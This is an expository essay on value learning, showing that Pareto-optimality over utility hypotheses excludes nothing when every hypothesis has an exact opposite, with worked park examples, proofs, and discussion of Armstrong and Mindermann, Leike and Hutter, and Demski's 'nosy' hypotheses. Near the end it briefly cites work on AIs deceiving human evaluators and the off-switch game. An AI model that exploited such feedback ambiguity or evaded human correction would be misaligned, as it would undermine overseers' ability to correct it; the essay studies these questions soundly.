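# Choosing an optimality criterion when hypotheses about human utility include exact opposites

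## Pareto improvements and the problem of exact opposites

Value learning is the attempt to build AI systems that infer what people want from evidence, such as what they say and choose, instead of following a goal programmed in advance. Such a system considers many candidate descriptions of what people want and usually has to act before the evidence has singled one out, so its designers need a criterion for acceptable action when the candidates disagree. The most modest criterion, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is that the system should never pass up a change that is better according to some candidates and worse according to none. But if every candidate comes with another that ranks all outcomes in the reverse order, no such change exists, and every possible action meets the criterion.

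### Terms, and a park to try them on

A utility function U assigns a number to each possible outcome so that an agent with the corresponding preferences chooses between gambles by comparing their expected values. Adding any constant to U, or multiplying it by any positive number, leaves those preferences unchanged, as Abram Demski, a researcher in the theory of rational agents, explains in *Comparing Utilities*, an essay that Habryka (2020) reposted in part under the same title. Multiplying U by a negative number reverses the preferences, so the function −U, the exact opposite of U, ranks U's best outcome last and its worst outcome first.

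A utility hypothesis is a utility function that may describe what the human wants, and the hypothesis set contains every utility hypothesis the learner has not ruled out. The weight w(U) is the probability the learner gives to hypothesis U. A policy π is a rule, possibly randomised, for what the system does in each situation, and U(π) is the expected utility of π under U. The baseline is the outcome against which we measure gains and losses.

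Suppose a system has to redesign a park by choosing two numbers. The first, x, runs from all lawn (−1) to all trees (1), and the second, y, runs from music (−1) to quiet (1). The baseline, (0, 0), is the park as it stands. The system has four hypotheses about what the visitors want.

| Hypothesis | What visitors want if it is true | Utility | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | trees | x | 0.40 |
| −T | lawn | −x | 0.10 |
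| Q | quiet | y | 0.35 |
| −Q | music | −y | 0.15 |

This problem involves only one decision, so a policy is a design (x, y) or a lottery over designs. All four utilities are linear, so a lottery has the same expected utility as its average design. Every policy is therefore equivalent to some design in the square.

A change from π to π′ is a Pareto improvement if U(π′) ≥ U(π) for every U in the hypothesis set and U(π′) > U(π) for at least one. A policy that admits no Pareto improvement is Pareto-optimal. If the system had only the hypotheses T and Q, this criterion alone would determine the design. Planting some trees is better by T and no worse by Q, and more quiet is better by Q and no worse by T, so the only Pareto-optimal design is (1, 1).

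### Why anyone applies Pareto to hypotheses

The case for applying Pareto to people rests on respect. Each person has a life that can go better or worse and can object to a change that makes it worse, and a change nobody can object to should go ahead.

None of this carries over to hypotheses. If the visitors want trees, then −T describes preferences that nobody has, and choosing a design that scores low by −T wrongs no one. The reason to apply Pareto to hypotheses is to avoid a choice that is worse whatever the truth. If π′ is a Pareto improvement on π, switching to π′ leaves the visitors no worse off under any hypothesis and better off under at least one, so the system can recognise π as a poor choice before it knows which hypothesis is true. Demski gives a similar reason in *Geometric UDT* (2025), where he tells a commenter that one can know an option is better by one's true values without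 knowing what those values are. He compares this to frequentist statistics, where one assumes a true population frequency and looks for guarantees about an estimate that hold whatever that frequency is.

A reader who prefers to maximise expected utility would also accept Pareto improvements. If every weight is positive, a change that lowers no score and raises at least one must raise the weighted average.

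The argument works only if the true hypothesis is in the set. The weights don't matter as long as they are positive, so a hypothesis with weight 0.0001 can block a change just as well as one with weight 0.40. This is right when the criterion is applied to people, since a person's objection doesn't count for less because few others share it. But it is odd for hypotheses, because the learner has already estimated how seriously to take each one, and the criterion doesn't use those estimates.

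### The proof

Call a hypothesis set closed under negation if it contains −U whenever it contains U.

1. Suppose π′ is a Pareto improvement on π. Then U(π′) > U(π) for some U in the set.
2. The set also contains −U, and −U(π′) < −U(π), so the change is worse by −U.
3. That contradicts the definition of a Pareto improvement. So no Pareto improvement exists, and every policy is Pareto-optimal.

The proof requires that U and −U evaluate the same outcomes of the same policy. It doesn't depend on the number of hypotheses or the range of available policies. The opposite can also have a different scale. For example, −3U + 7 would work as well as −U because it expresses the same preferences.

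The park's four hypotheses are closed under negation. Moving from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is better according to T and Q, which together hold 0.75 of the weight, but worse according to −T and −Q, so it is not a Pareto improvement. The design (1, 1) is Pareto-optimal, but so is (−1, −1), a bare lawn with loudspeakers, which is better than the baseline only according to hypotheses with a total weight of 0.25. Leaving the park alone is also Pareto-optimal, as is a coin toss between any two designs. Every policy is Pareto-optimal, so the criterion no longer excludes any.

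A single opposed pair is a much smaller problem. With the set {T, −T, Q}, any change in x is worse by T or by −T, so no Pareto improvement can change the trees. The pair does not restrict changes in noise. Moving from (0, 0) to (0, 1) is a Pareto improvement because it raises Q from 0 to 1 and leaves T and −T at zero. The Pareto-optimal designs are exactly those with y = 1, whatever the value of x. In the comments on *Geometric UDT*, Demski notes that a Pareto improvement cannot affect such a pair at all, since a gain for one would be a loss for the other.

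Randomisation keeps this loophole open even when U is sensitive to every detail of the world, so that no two outcomes tie. Suppose U gives three outcomes the values 0, 0.5 and 1. A fair coin toss between the worst and the best then has the same expected utility as getting the middle one for certain. Replacing the middle outcome with the toss makes no difference under U, and therefore none under −U, but may well be better under a third hypothesis.

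### Blocking every improvement without exact opposites

Exact opposites are sufficient to remove all Pareto improvements, but they are not necessary. Suppose the park's four hypotheses are replaced by three, x, y and −x−y. Under the third, trees and quiet are both bad. None of the three is the opposite of another. Now suppose a design at an interior point, where there is room to move in every direction, changes by (a, b). The new design is no worse under all three hypotheses only if a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0 and −a−b ≥ 0, which together require a = b = 0, so no Pareto improvement exists.

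The utilities in each blocked set add up to zero at every design, whether the set is x, y and −x−y or T, −T, Q and −Q. The general condition, which allows for differences in scale, is that for some strictly positive numbers c₁, …, cₙ the sum c₁U₁ + … + cₙUₙ is the same for every policy. This rules out Pareto improvements, because a Pareto improvement would raise at least one term of the sum and lower none, which would increase the sum.

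The converse is less obvious. It follows from Stiemke's theorem, a result about linear inequalities for which Grinberg (2017), in *Elementary derivations of some results of linear optimization*, gives a proof without any analysis. Write the hypotheses as a matrix A with one column for each, where the column lists how much that utility changes per unit of x and per unit of y. For a change v in the design, the row vᵀA then lists the gain or loss by each hypothesis. Stiemke's theorem is that exactly one of the following holds:

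- there is a vector c with every entry strictly positive and Ac = 0;
- there is a change v for which vᵀA has no negative entry and at least one positive entry.

The first alternative is the constant sum, and the second is a Pareto improvement. From an interior point, a small enough step in the direction v is always possible, so for linear utilities there is no Pareto improvement if and only if the positive numbers exist.

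Grinberg derives this from the Farkas lemma, by which either a vector b is a combination of the columns of A with non-negative coefficients, or some v satisfies vᵀA ≥ 0 and vᵀb < 0. The proof sets b to the negative of the sum of all the columns. If b is such a combination, adding 1 to each coefficient gives a strictly positive c with Ac = 0. Otherwise, the v from the lemma lowers no hypothesis's score and makes the total gain positive, so at least one score must rise.

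The set {T, −T, Q} illustrates the second branch. The sum c₁x − c₂x + c₃y is constant only if c₁ = c₂ and c₃ = 0, but the weights must all be strictly positive. A Pareto improvement must therefore exist, and more quiet is one. Near-opposites can also fail the condition. For example, the change (0.05, 1) raises both T = x and −x + 0.1y, which is almost −T, by 0.05. Two hypotheses rule out every Pareto improvement only if they are exact opposites, up to scale and an added constant. Three or more can rule out every improvement without any two being opposites, as x, y and −x−y show.

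At the edge of the square, the condition is still sufficient but no longer necessary. For example, with T and Q alone, (1, 1) is Pareto-optimal because the park ends there, even though x and y never cancel.

Assuming linear utilities loses little generality. If there are finitely many outcomes, a policy amounts to a lottery over them, and expected utility is linear in the probabilities for any utility function. An interior point is then a lottery that gives every outcome positive probability, and the condition becomes that c₁U₁ + … + cₙUₙ takes the same value on every outcome.

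The numbers c differ from the learner's weights. In the park example, they have to be equal within each pair, while the learner gives T four times the weight of −T. Even if the evidence favoured trees by a million to one, planting them would not be a Pareto improvement. It becomes one as soon as −T is removed from the hypothesis set, and not before. This criterion fits badly with a learner whose beliefs change gradually, because it treats a weight of 0.0001 the same as 0.40 but completely differently from zero.

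### The consensus spoiler

The difficulty first came up as a puzzle about people, which Slider raised in a comment on Demski's 2020 essay on comparing utilities (archived in *All of Slider's Comments + Replies* on the Alignment Forum). Moral philosophers have long argued about the "utility monster", a being who gets so much more utility from resources than anyone else that a utilitarian would have to give it everything. Slider proposed a companion figure, the "consensus spoiler". Suppose a community of 100 agents could agree on some choices, and the spoiler joins as the 101st, with preferences that put a coefficient of −1 on everyone else's utility. Whenever one of the hundred gains and none of the others loses, the spoiler loses, so the community of 101 has no Pareto improvements.

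The spoiler's utility is −(U₁ + … + U₁₀₀), so adding it to the other hundred utilities gives zero. This satisfies the general condition with every c equal to 1, so Slider's construction was correct as stated. The utilities x, y and −x−y are the same construction with a community of two.

Demski liked the idea but objected that the original version assumes one can already add up different people's utilities, which was the problem his essay addressed. To simplify it, he suggested an agent who opposes whatever the group chooses, and then, more simply, an agent whose preferences are the opposite of one member's. He wrote that any member would do, and that this "ensures that there can be no Pareto improvements."

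It does not, because, as Slider replied, the contrarian is indifferent wherever that member is, so there may still be room to improve things along that axis. This is the case of {T, −T, Q}. Demski's remark does hold for the stricter kind of improvement that benefits everybody, because no change can be better by both U and −U. Gordan's theorem, which Grinberg proves beside Stiemke's, covers changes that are better by every hypothesis. To rule those out, the numbers c need only be non-negative and not all zero. One opposed pair is enough, since c can be 1 for each of the two hypotheses and 0 for all the others.

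Slider also described a subtler kind of opponent. Suppose four agents care equally about three yes-or-no questions. Three of them each answer yes to two questions and no to one, and each has a different "no". Answering yes to all three questions gives each of these agents two thirds of what they want. The fourth agent answers no to every question, so it disagrees with that compromise on all three questions but with each of the other agents on only two. The four utilities again sum to zero, so Pareto improvements can be completely blocked even when no two agents are exact opposites.

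Slider thought that when no Pareto improvements exist, a social choice function, a rule that chooses on behalf of the group, would have to be indifferent between all options. He also thought that under the Pareto criterion nobody could thwart a mass murderer who wants as many deaths as possible. Demski answered that the rule must prefer a Pareto improvement where there is one, but where there is none it may prefer anything, including stopping the murderer. The hundred can still go ahead under the criterion, and he saw no reason for them to let the spoiler into their coalition. He did concede that the spoiler suggests Pareto-optimality "may not be weak enough" in extreme situations. That seems to concede too much, at least for the spoiler as Slider first defined it. The 101 utilities sum to zero, so adding the same positive amount to everybody's coefficient doesn't change any choice. A rule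 that ignores the spoiler is therefore equivalent to one that gives every agent, including the spoiler, a positive coefficient, so it already satisfies the criterion.

Five years later, Demski stated the problem for hypotheses about human values. *Geometric UDT* proposes letting such hypotheses bargain over a policy. At the end, Demski observes that no Pareto improvements are possible if the set of hypotheses is broad enough to contain the exact negative of every utility function in it. He adds that machine-learning methods will commonly produce such sets, and that another notion of optimality then seems necessary.

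## Why learning systems end up with opposite hypotheses

−U stays in the hypothesis set only if the learner's model class contains it, the prior gives it some weight, and the evidence never reduces that weight to zero. Standard methods usually meet these conditions. With some kinds of evidence, the learner can't even tell whether U or −U is more likely.

### Model classes closed under negation

In a linear model, the designer chooses measurable features φ of each outcome, and each utility hypothesis is a weighted sum θ·φ with its own coefficients θ. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for modelling how people choose routes and activities, describes a common way to fit such a model by adjusting θ until the predicted behaviour contains as much of each feature, on average, as the observed behaviour. If θ can be any vector up to some maximum length, the class of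 hypotheses is closed under negation, because −θ has the same length as θ. With x and y as the park's features, T has θ = (1, 0) and −T has θ = (−1, 0).

A neural network that can represent a utility function U can usually also represent −U. Its last layer usually multiplies the features from earlier layers by coefficients and adds a constant, so changing the signs of the coefficients and the constant negates the output for every input. The usual penalty on large coefficients is the same for U and −U because it squares each coefficient.

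A designer can break the symmetry by restricting the coefficients. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, allow only non-negative coefficients that add up to 1, so more of a feature is never bad. Applied to x and y, this would leave only T, Q and mixtures of the two, and (1, 1) would again be the only Pareto-optimal design. But this assumes that nobody prefers lawn or music. The restriction's effect also depends on which features the designer lists. If trees, (1 + x)/2, and lawn, (1 − x)/2, are separate features, then putting all the weight on trees gives the preferences of T, and putting it all on lawn gives those of −T. The hypotheses then include exact opposites again, even though no coefficient is negative.

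### Negation is a short instruction

A learner can also favour simple hypotheses. The standard way is to give U a prior weight proportional to 2^(−K(U)). Here K(U), the Kolmogorov complexity of U, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U in some fixed programming language. One might hope this prior favours what people really want over its opposite.

A prior that favours simple hypotheses hardly separates a utility function U from its opposite, −U. Suppose the prior weights each hypothesis by 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Adding an instruction to negate the output turns the shortest program for U into a program for −U. If that instruction takes c bits, then K(−U) ≤ K(U) + c, so −U gets at least 2^(−c) times the prior weight of U, which is 1/1024 when c = 10. The same argument works with U and −U swapped, and the prior might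 even favour the wrong one.

The number of bits c that negation takes depends on the language. In a contrived language it could be a million, but 2^(−1,000,000) is still greater than zero, which is all that Pareto-optimality requires.

### Evidence changes the weights and leaves the veto

Suppose the system asks visitors 20 questions, each offering two designs that differ only in their trees. Each answer independently matches what the visitors want with probability 0.8, and 16 of the 20 answers favour more trees. The probability of these answers is 0.8¹⁶ × 0.2⁴ if T is true and 0.2¹⁶ × 0.8⁴ if −T is true. The evidence therefore favours T by a ratio of (0.8/0.2)^(16−4) = 4¹² = 16,777,216, or about 17 million to one. A prior penalty of ten bits on −T would multiply this ratio by 1024, or 4⁵, which is the effect of only five more answers in favour of trees.

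Planting trees is still not a Pareto improvement, because it scores lower under −T. That hypothesis remains in the set, with a weight of about 0.00000006 if the two hypotheses started with equal weight. More questions would shrink this weight, but no finite number of them would bring it to zero, because someone who wants lawn and answers with 80% reliability could have given any sequence of answers.

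If the answers were perfectly reliable, a single one would eliminate −T, so −T keeps its veto only because the learner allows for human error, as any sensible learner must. The designer could instead drop every hypothesis with a weight below some cutoff, but then a small difference in the evidence can completely change the verdict. With equal starting weights and a cutoff of one in a million, 15 answers out of 20 favouring T would eliminate −T, but 14 would not.

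### Two explanations for the same behaviour

The odds of 17 million to one for T depend on knowing that the answers are 80% reliable. A visitor who wants lawn but answers correctly only 20% of the time would give the same 20 answers with the same probability. If the learner thinks there is one chance in a thousand that reliability is 20%, whatever the visitors want, the odds for T fall to about 999 to one, and more questions of this kind cannot raise them above 999 to one.

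Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They describe a person by a pair (p, R). The reward function R gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1, and the planner p turns a reward function into behaviour, including all the person's biases and mistakes. The learner has to work out p and R from the resulting policy, p(R). They assume the learner already knows that policy completely, so observing the person further would teach it nothing.

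Even so, every reward function remains possible. For any R, a planner that ignores R and always follows the observed policy would produce that policy. The opposite reward function can explain the behaviour without a planner that ignores reward. The negated planner −p, defined by (−p)(R) = p(−R), responds to any reward function as p would respond to its opposite. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so the pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) produce the same behaviour in every state. A visitor who always picks the design with more trees may want trees and choose well, or may want lawn and always choose as badly as possible.

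Some other ambiguities in inferring rewards disappear if the learner can watch someone act optimally in enough different environments. More environments don't help here, because the two pairs predict the same behavior in all of them.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out the hypothesis that a person always chooses the worst option, even if it seems far-fetched. Going from (p, R) to (−p, −R) takes two negations. They call a programming language c-reasonable if this operation, along with a few other basic ones, adds at most c bits to the length of any pair. In such a language, the lengths of (p, R) and (−p, −R) differ by at most c, since doing the operation twice returns the original pair. With a prior that favours short descriptions, the odds between the two pairs therefore start between 2^(−c) and 2^c, and no amount of observed behaviour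 changes them.

The simplest explanations of a person's behaviour also include a pair of opposites. Let R_π be the reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. A planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward reproduces the person's behaviour from R_π, and one that takes the lowest reproduces it from −R_π. Armstrong and Mindermann show that both explanations are among the shortest that fit. They argue, less formally, that any explanation people would accept as reasonable is longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is. It would have to explain, for instance, why irrelevant numbers distort what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If that is right, a simplicity prior gives both of these absurd explanations more weight than the true one.

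Other measures of simplicity don't fix this. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the result still holds if the measure includes running time as well as length. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That would exclude the absurd pairs above, but (−p, −R) would meet this requirement whenever (p, R) does, to within a few bits.

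If a learner can't rule out any of these possibilities, no policy guarantees it low regret, which is the shortfall from the best achievable result. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues which implies that, for any policy, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the worst possible. In the park, a design with trees at level x has a regret of 1 − x under T and 1 + x under −T. These add up to 2, the worst possible regret, so at least one is 1 or more.

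Two hypotheses can assign a person exactly opposite preferences without either one treating her as anti-rational. An ordinary difference in the beliefs they attribute to her is enough, as an example in Armstrong and Mindermann's appendix shows. Alice is playing poker against Bob, with a full house that loses only if he holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting with great confidence, and Alice calls. Perhaps she wants money and has judged from the cards that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and has judged from his confidence that he does have them. The two reward functions are exact opposites here, and calling is sensible under either one, given the belief that goes with it.

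A learner could tell which hypothesis is right by inspecting the procedure Alice uses to decide, but only if it already knows which part of that procedure represents the chance of winning. In practice, watching her in other situations, such as when she knows Bob's hand, would also help. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that interpreting her behaviour that way already assumes a great deal about how people pursue what they want.

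### What separates a reward from its opposite

Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative assumptions. These are beliefs that observation alone can't supply, about which reward functions are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They point out that people often agree about what somebody else wants, so people must share some of these assumptions.

To tell U from −U, the assumption can be fairly weak. In the park example, it is enough to assume that visitors are right more often than not. Much more is necessary to learn the whole utility function, and research on inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of rewards from behaviour, has mostly been about that harder problem. Three results make the difference visible:

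- Ng and Russell, who posed the problem in 2000, required the expert's total reward to beat that of every alternative policy by a margin, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts. This excludes −R, by which the expert would do worse than the alternatives.
- Suppose instead that people choose better actions more often, according to a known formula. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a theorem that their complete behaviour then determines R up to a term that depends only on a potential, a number attached to each state. R and −R can differ by such a term only if R expresses no preference between actions.
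- *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) assumes only that a person's average regret vanishes as she learns. In general, this reveals nothing beyond her preferred action in each state. For a single choice, even that excludes −R unless she is indifferent, because −R would make her worst option the preferred one.

These results concern what perfect knowledge of behaviour would reveal. With a finite number of noisy observations, the assumption restores odds like 17 million to one against −U, but −U still has positive weight and therefore a veto.

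The assumption can also be false. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) warns that the calculation then still gives a well-defined reward function, but it need not be the person's own. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives exact conditions, for each standard model of behaviour, on how far a person may depart from the model before the inference goes wrong. Relying on what people say about their lives doesn't avoid the problem. A reader of *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay on inferring utility functions from human behaviour, proposed starting from how people want their lives to go. The reply was that this assumes they aren't mistaken about that, and the reader admitted to being almost certainly mistaken.

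The same issue comes up when people compare options directly. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models the log-odds that someone prefers option i to option j as η + β(Rᵢ − Rⱼ). Here β ≥ 0 measures how much attention the person pays to the difference in reward, and η is a default tendency, such as a habit of picking the first option. Both can vary from pair to pair. If the defaults can take any value, they can account for whatever the rewards don't explain, so every reward function, including −R, fits every set of choice probabilities. If the defaults are zero, a majority for i over j implies that i has the higher reward, so a single such majority rules out −R.

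Attention also determines how fast the learner can find the right sign. Xing derives a lower bound on the number of answers the learner needs to decide whether the reward difference is δ or −δ. If attention is so low that answers are only 52.5% reliable, the learner needs at least 324 answers to keep the chance of error below 5%, and if people give no attention at all, no number of answers is enough.

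Systems that learn how far to trust each source of feedback face Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) train a reward function R on comparisons from several experts. Expert k has a trust value αₖ, which is negative if the expert systematically gives reversed answers. The probability of an answer depends only on the product of αₖ and the difference in R, so reversing the signs of R and every αₖ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Hosseini and colleagues prove that this reversal is the only ambiguity left, apart from a constant added to R, under suitable conditions on which comparisons overlap and with the largest |αₖ| fixed at 1.

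The method resolves the sign ambiguity by starting with R at zero and equal trust in every expert, so the first update follows the majority. In simulations with three reliable experts and one who always inverted the preferences, it found the right sign in all 200 runs. With one reliable expert and three inverted ones, it found the wrong sign every time. Because the data fit both signs equally well, the choice between them depends on the assumption that most experts are reliable.

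Even a correct model of how people choose is not always enough to tell opposite hypotheses apart. Suppose visitors compare photographs of designs, and the resolution is so low that they can't tell trees from lawn and think each is equally likely. Visitors who want trees and visitors who want lawn then both expect a utility of 0 from the design, halfway between 1 and −1. Both are indifferent between that design and the present park, so their answers can't separate T from −T. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) has an example with the same structure, in which people can't distinguish two of three actions. Some reward functions that fit their feedback then give the highest value to the worst action.

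### A universal class of environments

Pareto-optimality can also fail to rule out any policy when the uncertainty is about the environment rather than human utility. AIXI is a theoretical agent that learns by trial and error. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It doesn't know how its environment works, so it considers every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and maximises a weighted average of its expected rewards across them (a property called balanced Pareto optimality). Marcus Hutter, who invented AIXI, proved that it is Pareto-optimal over this class of environments. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that every policy is Pareto-optimal over this class, so Pareto-optimality doesn't distinguish AIXI from other agents.

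Their proof constructs what they call a "buddy environment" for the policy under attack.

1. Suppose a policy π is not Pareto-optimal. Then some other policy π̃ does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one.
2. In that one, the two policies must at some point act differently. Take the first history h′ that both could have produced and after which they choose different actions and π̃ does better. Say this happens at step k. Since π̃ gains something from step k onwards, rewards from then on must still count.
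3. Define a new environment μ. For the first k − 1 steps it gives exactly the observations and rewards in h′. If the agent then takes the action π would take, the reward is 1 forever. If it takes any other action, the reward is 0 forever.
4. In μ, the two policies receive the same rewards up to step k − 1. After that π gets 1 at every step and π̃ gets 0, so π does strictly better.
5. A program for μ needs only the finite history h′ and one action, so it exists even if π itself is too complicated to compute. So μ belongs to the class, which contradicts step 1.

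Suppose one policy for planting a new park starts with an oak and another starts with a birch. No matter how much better the birch does in other environments, the class contains one in which rewards are perfect forever after an oak and zero forever after a birch.

Like −T in the park, the environment μ that blocks the improvement may have negligible weight, but the criterion doesn't take weight into account. Evidence can't rule out μ before the two policies diverge, because μ reproduces h′ exactly and so agrees with everything the agent has seen by then. Considering only simpler environments isn't enough either, because μ has finitely many states and the proof works for any class that contains all such environments.

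−U is the exact opposite of U and reverses its ranking in every comparison. If a designer could justify dropping −U, Pareto improvements would become possible again. A buddy environment such as μ is not an exact opposite. It counts against a particular change, and another change may need a different buddy, so there is no single environment to remove.

The proof from the park example doesn't carry over to reversing all the rewards, from r to 1 − r, although that would look like a more direct way to imitate −U. U and −U evaluate the same behaviour, but an agent like AIXI sees its rewards and may act differently when they change, so it can do well both in an environment and in its reversal. Leike and Hutter avoid this problem because, in μ, both policies see the same history until they choose different actions.

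## When opposite hypotheses can both gain

The proof that exact opposites block every Pareto improvement assumes that U and −U evaluate the same outcomes. This assumption can fail for a system that learns, because its actions depend on the evidence, and the evidence depends on which hypothesis is true. The visitors will probably say whether they want trees or lawn and get what they asked for. The system can therefore do well by either hypothesis when that hypothesis is true.

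### Scoring each hypothesis in its own case

This example considers only the trees in the park. T and −T are equally likely, and the baseline is the present park, x = 0. The system asks the visitors whether they want trees or lawn, and the answer is right 90% of the time under either hypothesis. The system sets x = 1 if the answer is trees and x = −1 if it is lawn.

If T is true, x averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, a gain of 0.8 under T. If −T is true, x averages −0.8, a gain of 0.8 under −T. Following the answer produces a gain under both hypotheses, so it is a Pareto improvement, even though the hypothesis set is closed under negation.

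Both gains fall to 0 if we keep the same policy, visitors and evidence but score both hypotheses over both cases. The average of x is 0.8 in one case and −0.8 in the other, so it is 0 overall. No other policy does better, because any policy has a single overall average of x, and whatever T gains from it, −T loses.

An answer that is right with probability q gives each hypothesis a gain of 2q − 1 when that hypothesis is true. The method also works for the whole park if the system asks a second question, about noise, and all four hypotheses then gain 0.8. If T is true, the visitors don't care about noise and may answer the second question at random, but T's score doesn't depend on y.

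When each hypothesis is scored in its own case, the Pareto criterion again excludes some policies, though it is still weak. Suppose a policy sets x = s when the answer is trees and x = t when the answer is lawn. Raising s and lowering t by the same small amount is better under both hypotheses, so a policy is Pareto-optimal only if s = 1 or t = −1. This excludes leaving the park alone but still allows planting trees whatever the visitors say (s = t = 1), which scores 1 under T and −1 under −T.

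The Pareto criterion still ignores the weights on the hypotheses. If a system were 95% sure that the human wants trees, planting them whatever the answer would have a higher expected utility (0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90) than following the answer (0.80). By the Pareto criterion, neither policy improves on the other.

### Nosy hypotheses

Whether own-case scoring is right depends on what the visitors' utility function covers. Demski's *Geometric UDT* describes uncertainty about values as a single utility function that scores the world by whichever values are true. On this description, T never scores a world in which −T is true. But a utility hypothesis may also assign value to what happens in worlds where another hypothesis is true. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors", a name he credits to the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor.

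His example uses updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent chooses its whole policy in advance to maximize expected utility under its prior, and never updates on evidence. A superintelligent machine can fill the universe with puppies or with rainbows. People value only one of these, and each is equally likely to be the one. Rainbows are worth 100 if people value rainbows, and puppies are worth 90 if people value puppies. The machine can find out which one people value within three seconds of starting.

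| Policy | Expected utility, neither hypothesis nosy | Expected utility, both nosy |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what people don't value | 0 | 95 |

If neither hypothesis is nosy, the best policy is to find out what people value and make it, so the machine behaves as if it learned. In the last column, both cases count equally under each hypothesis. Always making rainbows is then worth 200 if people value rainbows and nothing otherwise, an average of 100. Making what people value satisfies each hypothesis in only one of the two cases, so its average stays at 95, and the machine makes rainbows whatever it observes.

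Puppies and rainbows are not exact opposites, because neither hypothesis treats the other's favourite as harmful. With T and −T, nosiness can remove every Pareto improvement. If each hypothesis gives a share n of its concern to the other's case, following the visitors' answer gives each a gain of 0.8(1 − 2n), which is 0.4 when n is a quarter and 0 when n is a half. If the shares differ, nosiness removes every Pareto improvement only when they add up to 1. They do so when both hypotheses weight every case by its probability, whatever the probabilities are.

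Demski argues that a utility function can reasonably depend on a case that never happens, because the actual world can contain good stand-ins for it. Somebody might work out in detail what the machine would have done if people had valued rainbows, or run a simulation of it. If mathematical statements are true or false, mathematics already contains descriptions of both cases. Anyone who cares about patterns in the Game of Life, a simple mathematical universe, even when nobody is running it, has nosy values. The dependence can also be indirect, for example if a powerful being simulates the other case and creates or destroys puppies in this one depending on what happens there.

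The objection that nosy preferences are just muddled beliefs fits some examples better than others. Suppose a trusted adviser tells someone that cows have feelings, and she concludes that eating them would have been wrong even if the adviser had said the opposite by mistake. Her reasoning is sound, but it requires only uncertainty about whether cows have feelings, with the adviser's word as evidence. It doesn't require a preference about what happens in a world where cows have no feelings. Opposition to torture is harder to explain this way, because most people who oppose torture would presumably still oppose it in a simulated society whose members had decided it was good.

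The simplest remedy is to give nosy hypotheses no weight. Demski rejects it because human values may well be nosy, and proposes a bargaining rule instead. A commenter on his essay suggested an easier fix, telling the system to match its actions to the values it observes where it is, rather than to maximise its best guess at those values everywhere. In effect, this imposes own-case scoring. If people's values are nosy, the system ignores part of what they care about. In the park example, that seems a small loss, because few visitors who want trees would give them up so that a park whose visitors prefer lawn gets trees too.

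Another commenter thought the machine that always makes rainbows was right, arguing that if people would be equally happy to have their values imposed on either universe, they don't need to find out which one they are in. Demski first replied that this confuses two situations. In one, people care half about puppies and half about rainbows, and rainbows are the better choice. In the other, they care about only one, without knowing which, and making rainbows regardless may be an avoidable catastrophe. But while working through his reply, he came to agree with the commenter that the value of tying the machine's goals to ours depends on our values not being nosy.

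### Opposites that no evidence separates

Even without nosy hypotheses, own-case scoring can't help if the evidence is equally probable under U and −U. The system then takes the same actions with the same probabilities in both cases, so U and −U evaluate the same outcomes and the original proof applies. The planner-reward pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) are an example, because they predict the same behaviour everywhere.

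How far such pairs rule out Pareto improvements depends on how the learner divides up its uncertainty. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the visitors systematically say the opposite of what they want, so that their answers are right 10% of the time instead of 90%. A learner could treat the four combinations of utility function and kind of visitor as separate hypotheses. Following the answers then gives a gain of 0.8 under the two hypotheses with reliable visitors and a loss of 0.8 under the two with reversed ones. Reliable visitors who want trees give the same answers as reversed visitors who want lawn, so under any policy the gain for one is the loss for the other. The remaining two hypotheses are paired in the same way, so the four scores always add up to zero and no Pareto improvement exists.

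Alternatively, the learner could keep only the two hypotheses T and −T and average over reliability within each. Each then gains 0.999 × 0.8 − 0.001 × 0.8 ≈ 0.798, so following the answers is a Pareto improvement again, even though the visitors are the same. This second description seems more sensible, since the visitors care about the park and not about how reliable their answers are. But following the answers is a Pareto improvement here only because the learner has assumed that reversed visitors are rare. If reliable and reversed visitors were equally likely, both gains would be zero.

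### Letting the human decide

A system can also use what people know by leaving a decision to them. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot considering an action whose value to a human, U, it doesn't know. The robot has three options. It can act without asking the human, which is worth U. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it, which is worth U, or switch the robot off, which is worth 0.

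Suppose the action is worth 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the human knows which. Acting at once is worth 0 on average, and so is switching off. Deferring is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, because the human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad.

In the park, the action could be planting trees everywhere (x = 1). Switching off leaves the park as it stands. We can score each hypothesis in its own case:

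| Option | Score under T | Score under −T |
|---|---|---|
| Plant at once | 1 | −1 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |
| Propose planting and wait | 1 | 0 |

Deferring is a Pareto improvement on both alternatives. If we instead score each hypothesis over both cases, deferring produces an average x of 0.5, a gain of 0.5 under T and a loss of 0.5 under −T.

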